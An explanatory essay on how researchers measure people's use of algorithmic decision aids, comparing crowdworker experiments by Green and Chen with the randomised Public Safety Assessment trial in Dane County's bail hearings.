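# Field trials and crowdworker studies as ways to measure how people use algorithmic decision aids

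## What is measured, and the two ways of measuring it

A decision aid is a computed score or recommendation shown to a person who keeps the final decision. Judges see them at bail hearings, child-protection workers when screening calls about a child, and doctors when making a diagnosis. How much good an aid does depends on its accuracy and on how people use it. Researchers measure how people use aids in two main ways. In a field trial, an institution's own decision-makers get the aid in a random share of their real cases, and their decisions take effect. In a crowdworker study, researchers recruit and pay people through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific to judge short written descriptions of cases, called vignettes, with or without the aid's advice.

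### One bail case, decided twice

In an invented case, police arrest a 27-year-old man for theft. He has two earlier convictions and once missed a court date. A statistical model estimates a 50% chance that, if released, he will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The recommendation printed under the score is cash bail, meaning he goes home only if he deposits money with the court.

The judge at the hearing has the score and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest on file. The defence lawyer mentions that the man has lived in the county for nine years and has a job. The judge releases him on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to come back that requires no payment. Discretion is the judge's freedom to depart from the recommendation, and an override is a decision that goes against it, as this one does.

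An online worker given the same case reads a few sentences about the man's age, charge and record, with the same 50% score underneath. She has to estimate how likely he is to miss court or be arrested again, and she clicks 40%. She has departed from the score, but she has not overridden anything, because nobody asked her whether to release him.

The details in the courtroom half of the example come from a field trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The aid was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score built from criminal history, current charge and age. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and has a separate flag for violence. A local rule turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't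 happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), courts, prosecutors and public defenders in each place choose that rule together, so the same scores may lead to different recommendations in different counties.

Clerks in Dane County calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. A case number has nothing to do with a defendant's record, so the two sets of cases were alike on average. Any difference in the judge's decisions beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the printout.

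Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran the online counterpart with 554 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read a tutorial, passed a comprehension test and then rated the risk in 25 profiles of real defendants, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. One randomly chosen group also saw the predictions of a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in courts, and the other saw only the profiles. Workers earned $2, plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. An answer of 40% for the man in the example would earn 6.7 cents if he kept to the terms of his release and 5.1 cents if he broke them.

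### Kinds of validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a study, and hold that no method guarantees it. On this view, neither set-up is valid or invalid in itself. The disputes over decision aids concern three of the types of validity they distinguish. Internal validity is how far a study supports the claim that what the researchers varied caused the observed difference. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks, places or times. Construct validity is how far a study measures what the researchers say it measures.

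A study of the bail case can have one of these without the others. Suppose workers who were shown the 50% score gave the man a rating ten points higher than workers who were not. The researchers chose at random who saw the score, so the score caused the difference, and internal validity is high. But random assignment does not establish whether the score would influence a judge with fifteen years of experience in bail hearings.

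Or suppose that ten counties each adopt a score and pass a bail reform in the same month, and the release rate rises in all ten. The finding holds across places, but the reform may have caused the entire increase, so the claim that the score raised release rates has little internal validity.

Construct validity can fail even when the other two kinds of validity hold. Suppose the ten-point gap appears again among judges in several states. It is still a gap in estimates of risk, and a bail decision also has to weigh the man's liberty. Two judges who agree on the 50% can disagree about whether it is high enough to hold him. A study that collects risk estimates therefore doesn't measure bail decisions, even if it reports its results that way. Green and Chen (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many policy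 decisions balance reducing risk against competing goals, so better predictions need not produce better decisions.

Field trials can have the same fault. The type of bond a judge orders does not determine whether a defendant is released, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) acknowledges about its own courtroom data. A researcher who counted each signature bond as a release and each order of cash bail as a detention would miscount the defendants who pay cash bail and go home.

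Critics also use the term ecological validity, which now usually means that a study resembles the setting where its results will apply. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something much narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue and the object behind it, as *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* recounts. A paper from acoustics, *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, breaks the resemblance in the current meaning into participants, conditions and task. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the term in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 80 papers, to criticize the field's usual format, in which participants see one isolated case after another and never use the system over time as its real users do.

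Dividing the term into these parts is useful because a study can get one part right and miss the rest. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2020) objects to using crowdworkers as stand-ins for judges, and the most obvious mismatch there is in the participants. Recruiting sitting judges to read vignettes would fix that mismatch but not the difference in stakes, since nobody would go to jail because of their answers.

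Resemblance between a study and a setting is a reason to expect the result to carry over, but it is weaker evidence than a test in that setting. Even a trial run in one courtroom may mislead about the next. The settings that a study might need to resemble also vary more than the critics' phrase suggests. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a PSA trial in Utah in which judges made the first release decision from paper files, with no live hearing. They had the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history they chose to look up online and, in some cases, the score. A written vignette is a poor copy of the Dane County hearing, but it is much closer to what a Utah judge works from.

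### Measures of use

Reliance here means the change in a person's judgement or decision caused by the aid's advice. Lai and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. They note that workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect how much people rely on a system.

Agreement, the share of decisions that match the advice, is the easiest thing to count but also the easiest to misread, because people might have made the same decisions without the advice. Suppose that judges who see a recommendation follow it in 75% of cases. Suppose researchers also compute the recommendation in cases where they keep it hidden, and find that the judges' decisions match it 70% of the time. Judges and the model often reach the same decision because both react to factors such as a long criminal record. Showing the advice therefore raised agreement by only 5 percentage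 points, even though 75% looks like heavy reliance. Override rates have the same weakness. The 25% of decisions that went against the visible advice look like resistance, but 30% would have gone against it if it had been hidden.

Real effects can be small. In the courtroom data analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showing the judge the PSA recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the plausible range is roughly 2 to 10 points.

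Switching is a closer measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions that people changed to match the advice, divided by the number in which they disagreed with it at first. In 100 cases with the invented numbers, the person disagrees with the advice at first in 30 and switches to match it in 5 of those, so the switch fraction is 5 out of 30, or about 17%. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as agreement of 75%, an effect of 5 points or a switch fraction of 17%.

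For estimates on a scale, researchers use weight on advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the online worker first puts the man's risk at 30%, then sees the 50% and settles on 40%, she has moved 10 points out of a possible 20, and her weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2 here.)

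*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A worker who starts at 49%, sees advice of 50% and ends at 52% gets a weight of 3, even though the shift means almost nothing. Some studies use absolute distances, which hides the direction of movement. A worker who starts at 30%, sees advice of 50% and drops to 20% then scores 0.5, the same as a worker who rises to 40%.

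The fourth measure is the effect of access on decisions. Researchers compare decisions made when the aid was available with decisions made when it was not, so they don't need to record anyone's initial judgment. This measures the effect of having the aid available, whether or not it is used, since a judge may have the printout and never look at it. A null result for the release rate doesn't show that individual decisions stayed the same. If the score leads judges to release five people they would have held and to hold five they would have released, the rate doesn't change.

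### Why the first judgement matters

Measuring either weight on advice or switching requires recording a person's judgement before they see the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments in which crowdworkers predicted apartment prices with a model's help, explains why. A final answer close to the model's may come from someone who started far away and moved a long way, or from someone who started close and did not move. The first two experiments could not distinguish these two cases, so for the third the researchers recruited 1,000 new workers and collected their first predictions for all twelve test apartments before mentioning the model.

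A crowdworker study can require participants to make a decision before they see the algorithm's advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants made a first prediction about bail cases, saw the score in selected cases, and then made a final prediction. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first decision before giving advice.

A working court usually cannot record a judge's decision before the judge sees the risk score, because the judge makes one order per hearing and the score is already in the file. To get a first judgement, researchers would have to persuade the court to withhold the score until the judge had committed to a provisional order. This would change the hearing they set out to study, and the extra step may well change the result too. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019),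 Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a risk score to crowdworkers. For both bail and loans, final predictions were most accurate when the crowdworkers had to make their own prediction before seeing the score. Raees and Papangelis, drawing on studies up to 2025, also list techniques that make people think before accepting advice among those with a positive influence.

Green and Chen did not collect first estimates in *Disparate Interactions*, but they used a partial substitute. They showed the same 500 defendants to both groups and took the average answer of the workers who didn't see the score as the starting point for those who did. This gives a figure much like weight on advice for each defendant, but it doesn't show how much each worker changed their mind. They still had to drop 112 defendants for whom the score and the starting point were less than five points apart. The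 method also needs about 14 people in each group to judge the same defendant, whereas a court decides each case once.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Measuring how well people decide is harder than measuring what they decide, because a bail decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The court learns within months whether a released defendant came back, but nobody learns what a defendant held until trial would have done. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, since they belong mostly to the people judges thought most likely to flee or reoffend.

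In a field trial, comparing arrests with and without a risk score can be misleading. If the score leads judges to jail more people, arrests among those released may fall, and the score will look like a success even if many of the extra people in jail would have done nothing wrong. The outcome data don't record the harm to them, a gap that Imai and colleagues try to work around with a statistical method.

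Crowdworker studies run into the problem earlier, when researchers choose the cases. In both of their 2019 studies, Green and Chen needed to know every defendant's outcome to score the workers' answers and pay bonuses, so they included only defendants whom courts had released. Their workers never judged anyone whom a real judge had held until trial, and the model advising them was also trained on released defendants. Using data from a field trial does not remove the limit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County records to simulate other ways of assigning the score to cases, but could determine what defendants went on to do only where the judge had originally released them.

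## The case for controlled experiments with crowdworkers

Limiting an experiment to released defendants also has an advantage, because researchers know how every case ended. The case for crowdworker studies is that researchers control every part of the task, so they can make comparisons that a court would never permit and repeat them if a result looks doubtful.

### What control makes possible

An experimenter can give the same case to thirty people, show the score to half of them and compare the answers, so differences between cases don't affect the comparison. She can also record each person's judgement before they see the advice, change one feature of the display at a time, or make up the advice.

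Researchers in this field often write the supposed model's output themselves. Lai and colleagues list eleven studies that did this, some to set how accurate the aid was and others to control which mistakes it made. A researcher who wants to know whether people notice a badly wrong score can plant one in every tenth case. In a bail court, the same test could put people in jail because of a made-up number. Lai and colleagues also caution that real models behave in complicated ways, and that results from unrealistic output may not carry over to real aids.

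Researchers who already know the outcomes can test conditions that could not exist outside an experiment. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, a program chose the cases in which crowdworkers saw the score. To find the best such a program could do, the researchers added a version that showed the score only when it was closer to the truth than the worker's own answer. A court could not use this version, because it requires knowing in advance whether the defendant will return. On a scale where 1 is perfect, workers averaged 0.825 with this version, 0.781 with the real program and 0.719 with no advice.

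These studies are also cheap. Green and Chen collected the 13,850 predictions in *Disparate Interactions* within a week, paying about $2,000 to the workers whose answers they kept. At that price, other researchers can check a result by rerunning the study on the same defendants, which is impossible with a field trial. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) repeated one condition of a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which crowdworkers predicted reoffending, using the same defendants and protocol. Neither the workers' accuracy nor their two error rates differed significantly from the original. When the pandemic began, Green and Chen worried that it had changed who was working on Mechanical Turk or how they behaved, so they reran a pilot from December 2019 with 250 new recruits. Across the 100 defendants in both rounds, the detention rates had a correlation of 0.97.

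### Workers with the score did worse than the score

Green and Chen's three experiments are the best-developed example of what this control can produce. For the first, *Disparate Interactions*, 601 workers finished the task in June 2018, and Green and Chen dropped 47 for failing the attention or comprehension checks. They built the risk model from the records of 47,141 released felony defendants, of whom 29.8% had missed court or been arrested again. The model used five facts about each person: age, type of charge, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and any earlier failure to appear. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who kept them, it rated the first as riskier about 67% of the time, roughly as often as the tools courts use. The workers saw the same five facts plus race and gender, since judges see those too.

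The bonus depended on a formula that makes honesty the best policy:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. A worker who believes the risk is 30% can expect a reward of 0.79 by answering 30%, 0.75 by answering 50% and 0.70 by answering 0%.

Workers without the score earned an average reward of 0.756, and workers with it earned 0.786. Following the score alone would have earned 0.807. The workers who saw the score could have matched it by copying it every time, but 64.1% did worse and only 23.7% did better. The more confident these workers were, the less accurate they tended to be, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

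The paper's title refers to its results on race. When the score was higher than the average guess of workers who hadn't seen it, seeing the score moved other workers' guesses 0.68 of the way towards it for black defendants and 0.54 of the way for white defendants. The score's influence was therefore 25.9% stronger for black defendants, which is the paper's most quoted figure. When the score was lower than the average guess, race made no difference to its influence. Workers who saw the score also guessed above it in 30.0% of their predictions about black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants.

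The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. On average, a high score raised the estimate by 7.7 points for black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants, a gap of 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was statistically significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately (p = 0.003), but not when they first averaged the predictions for each defendant (p = 0.076). Part of the pattern seems to come from workers counting criminal records twice. Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests and convictions, and workers raised their estimates for a long record even though the model had already taken it into account.

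### Six ways of showing the same score

At the end of the first experiment, 156 workers described how they used the score. About half started from the score and adjusted it, and 37% formed their own judgment before looking at it. Green and Chen made both approaches conditions in their second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. It ran in March 2019 with 1,156 workers on bail cases and 732 on loans. Each worker judged 40 of 300 cases and earned $2 plus up to $2 more for accuracy. The loans were real loans from the company Lending Club, and workers estimated the chance that the borrower would default.

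One group saw no score, and a second saw the score as a plain number. For a third, the answer form came already filled in with the score, and workers could change it. A fourth made a prediction, then saw the score and predicted again. A fifth got the score with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down, and a sixth learned after each answer what the person had actually done. These are the average scores of four of the groups, with the model's own for comparison:

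| Condition | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Feedback is a standard way to train people, so the most surprising result is that showing workers the real outcomes wiped out nearly all the benefit of the score in the bail task. Green and Chen could see why because they had every answer in order. In this group, 42.9% of answers matched the score on the first bail case, compared with an average of 26.4% on the following 39. The feedback was binary (the event had happened or it hadn't), and many workers responded by moving their own answers towards 0% and 100%, which the payment formula penalizes.

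Explanations did not help either. Having workers make a prediction before seeing the score helped in two ways. Their predictions improved after they saw the score, and their initial predictions were already better than those of workers who never saw a score (0.772 against 0.750 for bail), apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases. A court trial that only compared hearings with and without a printout could not have separated these two effects.

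The display mattered about as much as the model did, though the differences look small. Green and Chen estimate that the gap between the best and worst displays in the bail task was equivalent to changing the model's performance by 3.4%. The displays also ranked in nearly the same order for bail and for loans. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* later reused the 300 bail cases and tested 220 new workers in the condition where people predict first. They too did worse than the model advising them, averaging 0.770 against its 0.802.

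No display made workers good judges of the model. Only the loan group that got explanations relied on the score more when it was more accurate, and three of the five bail groups relied on it less when it was more accurate. The racial gap was in the same direction under every display, but its size varied widely. When the score was higher than the unaided guess, the group that saw it as a plain number moved 0.50 of the way toward it for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 among workers who made their own prediction before seeing the score. In the 2018 experiment, a nearly identical condition produced a gap of 0.14.

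### Separating the prediction from the decision

Participants in both of these experiments only estimated risk. The third tested whether a score changes how people weigh risk against other things, such as a defendant's liberty. Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show this, because if detentions rise, people may have come to believe that defendants are more dangerous, or they may have become less willing to tolerate the same danger.

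To tell the two apart, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each decision-maker thought the defendant was. Asking them would have drawn everyone's attention to risk, whether or not they saw a score, and spoiled the comparison. So they had some people estimate risk and others make decisions. In May 2020 they recruited 2,685 workers, kept the 2,140 who passed the checks, and assigned about half to bail and half to government loans for home improvement. Within each half, some saw the score and some did not. A quarter of the workers estimated the risk in 40 cases, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions in 30 cases drawn from the same 300. Everyone earned $3, and the people making estimates could earn another dollar for accuracy. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each defendant as a proxy for what the decision-makers believed.

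In the bail task, the score lowered the average estimate of risk from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. That looks like a success, but the link between risk and detention had become steeper. Someone whom workers saw as a 30% risk was 6.3 points less likely to be detained if the score was on the screen, and someone at 60% was 8.7 points more likely. Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average, so the steeper link hurt them more. The gap between black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. (The average rates per defendant, which the paper also gives, imply a smaller change, from 9.0 to 9.6.)

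In the loan task, seeing the score lowered workers' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change that could be due to chance, even though the lower estimates should have reduced it sharply. At almost any given level of estimated risk, workers who saw the score were more than twice as likely to reject an applicant.

The paper's abstract reports a 1.9% rise in racial disparity and an 8.3% cut in government aid, but both figures are percentage points. They come from simulations that compare the behaviour Green and Chen observed with a hypothetical in which the score changed only people's estimates of risk. In that hypothetical, workers would have rejected 14.9% of loan applicants. When the score also changed how they weighed risk, they rejected 23.2%, or 8.3 points more. Compared with having no score, the simulated score reduced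 loans by only 1.0 point. For bail, the gap between the races was 5.6 points in the hypothetical and 7.5 points when the simulation included the change in how people weighed risk. That change also lowered detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants.

The loan figure may also partly reflect a difference in incentives. Workers who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to study the score, whereas workers who made decisions got a flat $3. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, their rejection rate would have stayed near 22% while the other group's estimates dropped, and the difference would have appeared in the analysis as caution. Decisions about individual applicants did move with the estimates to some extent, so the decision-makers didn't ignore the score entirely. The bail result is less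 vulnerable to this problem because the average estimate there barely changed.

### What Green and Chen say about laypeople

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen caution that judges might behave differently from crowdworkers because judges know more about pretrial risk, usually get more information about the tool, and may be less willing to take advice. They cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could beat their own predictions. They also note that the experiment might understate some problems. Workers read the word "black" or "white" in a profile, but a judge sees a face and a name, so the racial effect could be stronger in court. Workers also made only 25 predictions in 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens after a year of using a score. In the second paper, Green and Chen add that turning decisions into prediction tasks may overstate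 the importance of accuracy, and that the design leaves out due process and a defendant's right to contest a claim.

The researchers still think the results are relevant to courts, for two reasons. Judges in other experiments fell for many of the same cognitive illusions as everyone else. And studies of court records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida, found racial disparities in how judges used risk scores, similar to those among the workers. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because many things could widen a racial gap in a court, so a gap in the same direction doesn't show that judges were doing what the workers did.

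The best argument for crowdworker experiments is that they can reveal some faults before officials start using a tool. Data on how officials use it exist only once it is in use, and by the time anyone finds a fault, it may have affected thousands of people. In the third paper, Green and Chen propose testing a new aid on laypeople, then testing it on professionals in an experiment, and then studying its use in practice. Experiments with laypeople are faster, allow larger samples and tighter control, and can supply hypotheses for the slower studies. Green and Chen accept that some problems would appear only in real use.

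### A field result also comes from one setting

Researchers who run trials in courts tend to rank crowdworker experiments below field trials. To explain why they ran their trial, Imai and colleagues list *Disparate Interactions* among studies that rely on "observational data or hypothetical vignettes". The label is a little unfair, since the profiles described real people with known outcomes, but the workers' answers had no consequences for those people. The economists Falk and Heckman (2009) dispute this ranking in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*. Their paper is about laboratory experiments in economics, many of them with students, but the reasoning applies just as well to crowdworkers.

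They begin with the premise that any outcome has many causes. Write the outcome as

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

In a bail case, Y might be the chance of detention and X₁ might be whether the judge sees a score. The other Xs are everything else that affects Y, such as the judge's experience, the length of the docket and the local jail's capacity. The effect of seeing the score is the change in Y when X₁ changes and the other Xs stay fixed.

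The next premise is that causes usually interact. The score has the same effect everywhere only if its contribution simply adds to that of the other causes, as in Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, Xₙ). If it doesn't, the effect depends on the values of the other Xs. (For a cause that comes in amounts, such as a tax rate, φ must also be a straight line. Otherwise the effect of a change depends on its size and on the starting point.)

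An experiment with crowdworkers measures the effect of a decision aid under one set of conditions, and a trial in a court measures it under another, so their results can differ and both be correct. Neither study gives the effect under a third set of conditions without a model of how the conditions combine to produce it. Falk and Heckman conclude that a field setting is no more real than a laboratory unless the researcher first specifies which people and setting the result is for.

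Their example is gift exchange, the idea that workers repay a generous wage with extra effort. In laboratory experiments, students playing employees worked harder for higher pay even when they could have slacked off without penalty. A field study of people who trade sports cards found weaker signs of this behaviour. Although the card traders were studied in a real market, an employer setting factory wages has no obvious reason to think that factory workers resemble them more than students.

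The same thing can happen with bail. Suppose a score raises the chance of detention by 10 percentage points when the people using it are inexperienced and in a hurry, but has no effect when they are experienced and have plenty of time. A trial in a calm court with veteran judges would find no effect, while a crowdworker study would find the 10-point increase. A county where newly appointed magistrates rush through a long list of cases would do better to rely on the crowdworker study.

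That example works only because it assumes that experience and hurry are the only causes that matter. The magistrates also answer for their decisions, see the defendant, know the local jail and decide such cases every week, while crowdworkers do none of these things. Any of these differences could change the effect. Falk and Heckman's argument shows that a court trial is not automatically the better guide, but it applies equally to the crowdworker study, which also needs a model to apply its result elsewhere. Nobody has a tested model for predicting a judge's response to a score from a crowdworker's.

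Field trials also regain much of their advantage once researchers specify the setting they want to learn about, as Falk and Heckman say they must. If the question is what effect the score will have in Dane County next year, a trial there this year will involve nearly all the same relevant causes, while a study on Mechanical Turk will involve few of them. Falk and Heckman's argument therefore supports crowdworker studies most strongly when the question is not about a particular institution.

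Falk and Heckman defend student samples on the grounds that most economic theories make predictions about people in general, so any group of people can test them. This defence covers only some claims about decision aids. If a legislator says that a more accurate score will always lead to better decisions, because people simply feed better estimates into the same judgement, an experiment on 2,140 laypeople can prove the legislator wrong. But experiments on laypeople don't test the claim that trained judges will use the score well because of their training. Lurie and Mulligan's objection to using crowdworkers as stand-ins for judges is aimed at studies that treat the second claim as if it were the first.

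### Showing a mechanism and estimating an effect

Researchers who study decision aids have two aims that call for different evidence. One is to estimate how an institution will respond to an aid, such as how much a particular court's detention rate will change if it adopts a particular risk score. The other is to show that a mechanism can occur, such as a risk score making people weigh risk more heavily without noticing.

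Researchers need the right people, task and conditions to make an accurate estimate, because every interacting cause can change the result. To show that a mechanism can occur, they need only one well-controlled case, and the sample doesn't have to represent a wider population. The effect does have to be real, and the researchers must have ruled out other explanations for it.

Experiments with crowdworkers can show how a decision aid changes people's judgments, but they can't reliably estimate how large the change will be in practice. In Green and Chen's work, the gap in the score's influence between black and white defendants was 0.14 in one experiment and 0.38 in the next, although the two used the same platform, the same source of cases and almost the same display. With a different display, the gap fell to 0.07. If the size varies this much among crowdworkers, there is little reason to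 expect any of these numbers to hold in a court. The figures of 1.9 and 8.3 points in the third experiment suggest that the change in how people weigh risk can be large enough to matter, but they can't be used to forecast its size in any court or loan office. Green and Chen mostly keep to this limit, and write that harm would follow "if these observed behaviors occur in practice".

Comparing displays falls between the two aims. A court choosing how to present a score needs to know which design is better, not the exact benefit of each, and a ranking may carry over from crowdworkers to judges even if the measured benefits do not. The close match between the bail and loan rankings is encouraging, but it covers only two tasks and one kind of participant, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for judges.

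This matters for the proposal to test aids on laypeople first. If workers react badly to a display, there is good reason to check for the same reaction in judges before using it. Even if workers react well, judges may have trouble with it because of habits or incentives that crowdworkers don't share. A court that relied on crowdworkers to choose its designs could also reject a good one without trying it on judges. Workers who saw outcomes moved their estimates sharply towards 0% or 100% after a single case, but a judge with years of experience of defendants who did and didn't come back might not.

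## The case for randomised trials inside institutions

A court can find out what effect a risk score will have there by using it in a randomly chosen set of cases and leaving it out of the rest. Supporters of field trials argue that this is the only way to find out, because what people do with a score depends on who else reads it, how much time they have and what happens to them if they release the wrong person. Researchers can't build all of these conditions into an online task, partly because they don't know in advance which ones matter. An online task also ends when the worker gives an answer, so it can't show whether a score reduces missed court dates or days in jail. To measure that, researchers have to compare these outcomes between people whose hearings included the score and people whose hearings did not.

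In *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), a press release from the Dane County Community Justice Council, the legal scholar James Greiner argues that well-meant reforms sometimes do harm, that small changes sometimes bring large, unexpected improvements, and that a credible test is the only way to know. Carlo Esqueda, then the council's chair, adds that even a recognised best practice may have unforeseen results in a new place.

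Comparing a court before and after it adopts a score would not be a credible test, because other reforms may affect outcomes over the same period. Dane County began using the PSA in April 2017, in the middle of several such reforms. In July 2016, a new court rule had cut the average wait in jail before a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. Released defendants could sign up for text-message reminders of court dates starting the same month the PSA arrived. In June 2017, the county stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant. Anyone who compared 2018 with 2015 would have credited the PSA with the effects of all these changes. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, make this point about before-and-after methods in general. In a trial, the reminders and the new rule apply equally to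 cases with and without the score, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

### How the Dane County trial worked

The county ran the trial with Greiner's Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners, called judges in some of the research papers, hold first hearings in Dane County. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases.

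The hearings took place each weekday afternoon in a courtroom attached to the jail. A commissioner typically saw between 20 and 40 people, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner could read the charges and the police affidavit on a desktop computer and look up earlier cases in the state's court database. A prosecutor and a public defender both spoke. The main choice was between a signature bond and cash bail. Nobody used Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail because it was too burdensome, so a commissioner who wanted to keep a person in jail set a high bail amount. By law the amount could only be as high as necessary to make the defendant return to court, so commissioners thought mainly about the risk of a missed hearing.

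Two county employees calculated the scores. In even-numbered cases, which were to have the PSA, they printed at least four copies and gave one each to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defender. In odd-numbered cases, their software blocked printing. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a score. The court clerk usually read the number aloud at the start of a hearing, so everyone in the room could tell whether there should be a printout. Greiner and colleagues believe that all but a handful of cases followed the rule.

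The lab randomised hearings rather than people, so a person arrested twice could have a score at one hearing and none at the next. It chose this design because the developers of the PSA had also treated each hearing separately, and because court staff could follow an odd-even rule without help. However, a commissioner might remember a score from someone's earlier case. In Utah, the lab later assigned the score by defendant.

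Commissioners often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the PSA's recommendation, though the lawyers usually got their copies of the printout only minutes before the session began. The commissioner normally mentioned the score when announcing a decision, and if nobody had brought it up, the assessor often did. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the score and the lawyers' responses to it, which is the relevant effect for a county deciding whether to adopt the PSA. A study in which online workers read a number on a screen can't reproduce that effect.

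### Results from the first year

The trial produced two sets of results that are easy to confuse. The interim data cover only the first 12 months of cases, with one year of follow-up. Greiner and colleagues reported on all 2,262 arrests from that year. Imai and colleagues used only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* later did the same.

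In those 1,891 cases, commissioners ordered a signature bond 705 times out of 943 without the PSA printout and 705 times out of 948 with it. Agreement with the PSA's recommendation rose from 69.9% without the printout to 75.5% with it, the increase of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) described earlier. The overall rate of signature bonds barely changed because decisions shifted in both directions and the shifts largely offset each other. When the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners ordered a signature bond in 57% of cases without the printout and 48% with it. When it recommended a signature bond, they ordered cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it.

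The full set of 2,262 arrests has the same pattern. With the printout, commissioners gave fewer signature bonds to people with a new-crime score of 4, 5 or 6 and more to people with a score of 2. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail amounts varied less with the PSA, with a standard deviation of about $43,000 compared with $60,000 without it, and called this effect strong. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because their test works properly only when amounts roughly follow a bell curve. Most people in this group had bail of $0, and one amount was $1,000,000. A few very large amounts on one side of the comparison could produce the whole difference.

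The researchers found no significant effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness, but warned that they had only about a fifth of the information they would eventually have. For missed court dates, they could not rule out a change of 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

### The final report

The final results came in January 2024, after the lab had followed cases from the whole 30 months. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the PSA had moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. They give the figures for people with a new-crime score of 5, the second-highest level:

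| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The 13-point fall in signature bonds is large for a trial of this kind, and most of it was offset by a rise in small cash bail. The change in higher bail was not statistically significant. However, these results are for only one score level, and the report describes the overall changes as modest.

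Defendants' later outcomes did not measurably change. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluators also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. They concluded that the PSA had not brought the improvements the county hoped for, but had not done harm either. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the PSA, also helped fund the research, so the evaluators had no obvious reason to understate the tool's benefits.

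Hanson had expected a different result. When the researchers interviewed him in December 2019, three weeks before the last cases entered the trial, he called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. Greiner asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he replied. He had used the score for more than two years and had presided over most of the hearings, but he could not see what would have happened without it.

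He also said that he paid little attention to the printout's violence flag, but in flagged cases signature bonds were about 15% less common when he and his colleagues had the PSA. The interim report suggests that he may still have been right. People with a flag tend to have long criminal records, which the printout set out more clearly than the other papers did, so he may have reacted to the record. The trial showed that the decisions had changed, which interviews alone could not have done, but its data can't show which part of the printout changed them.

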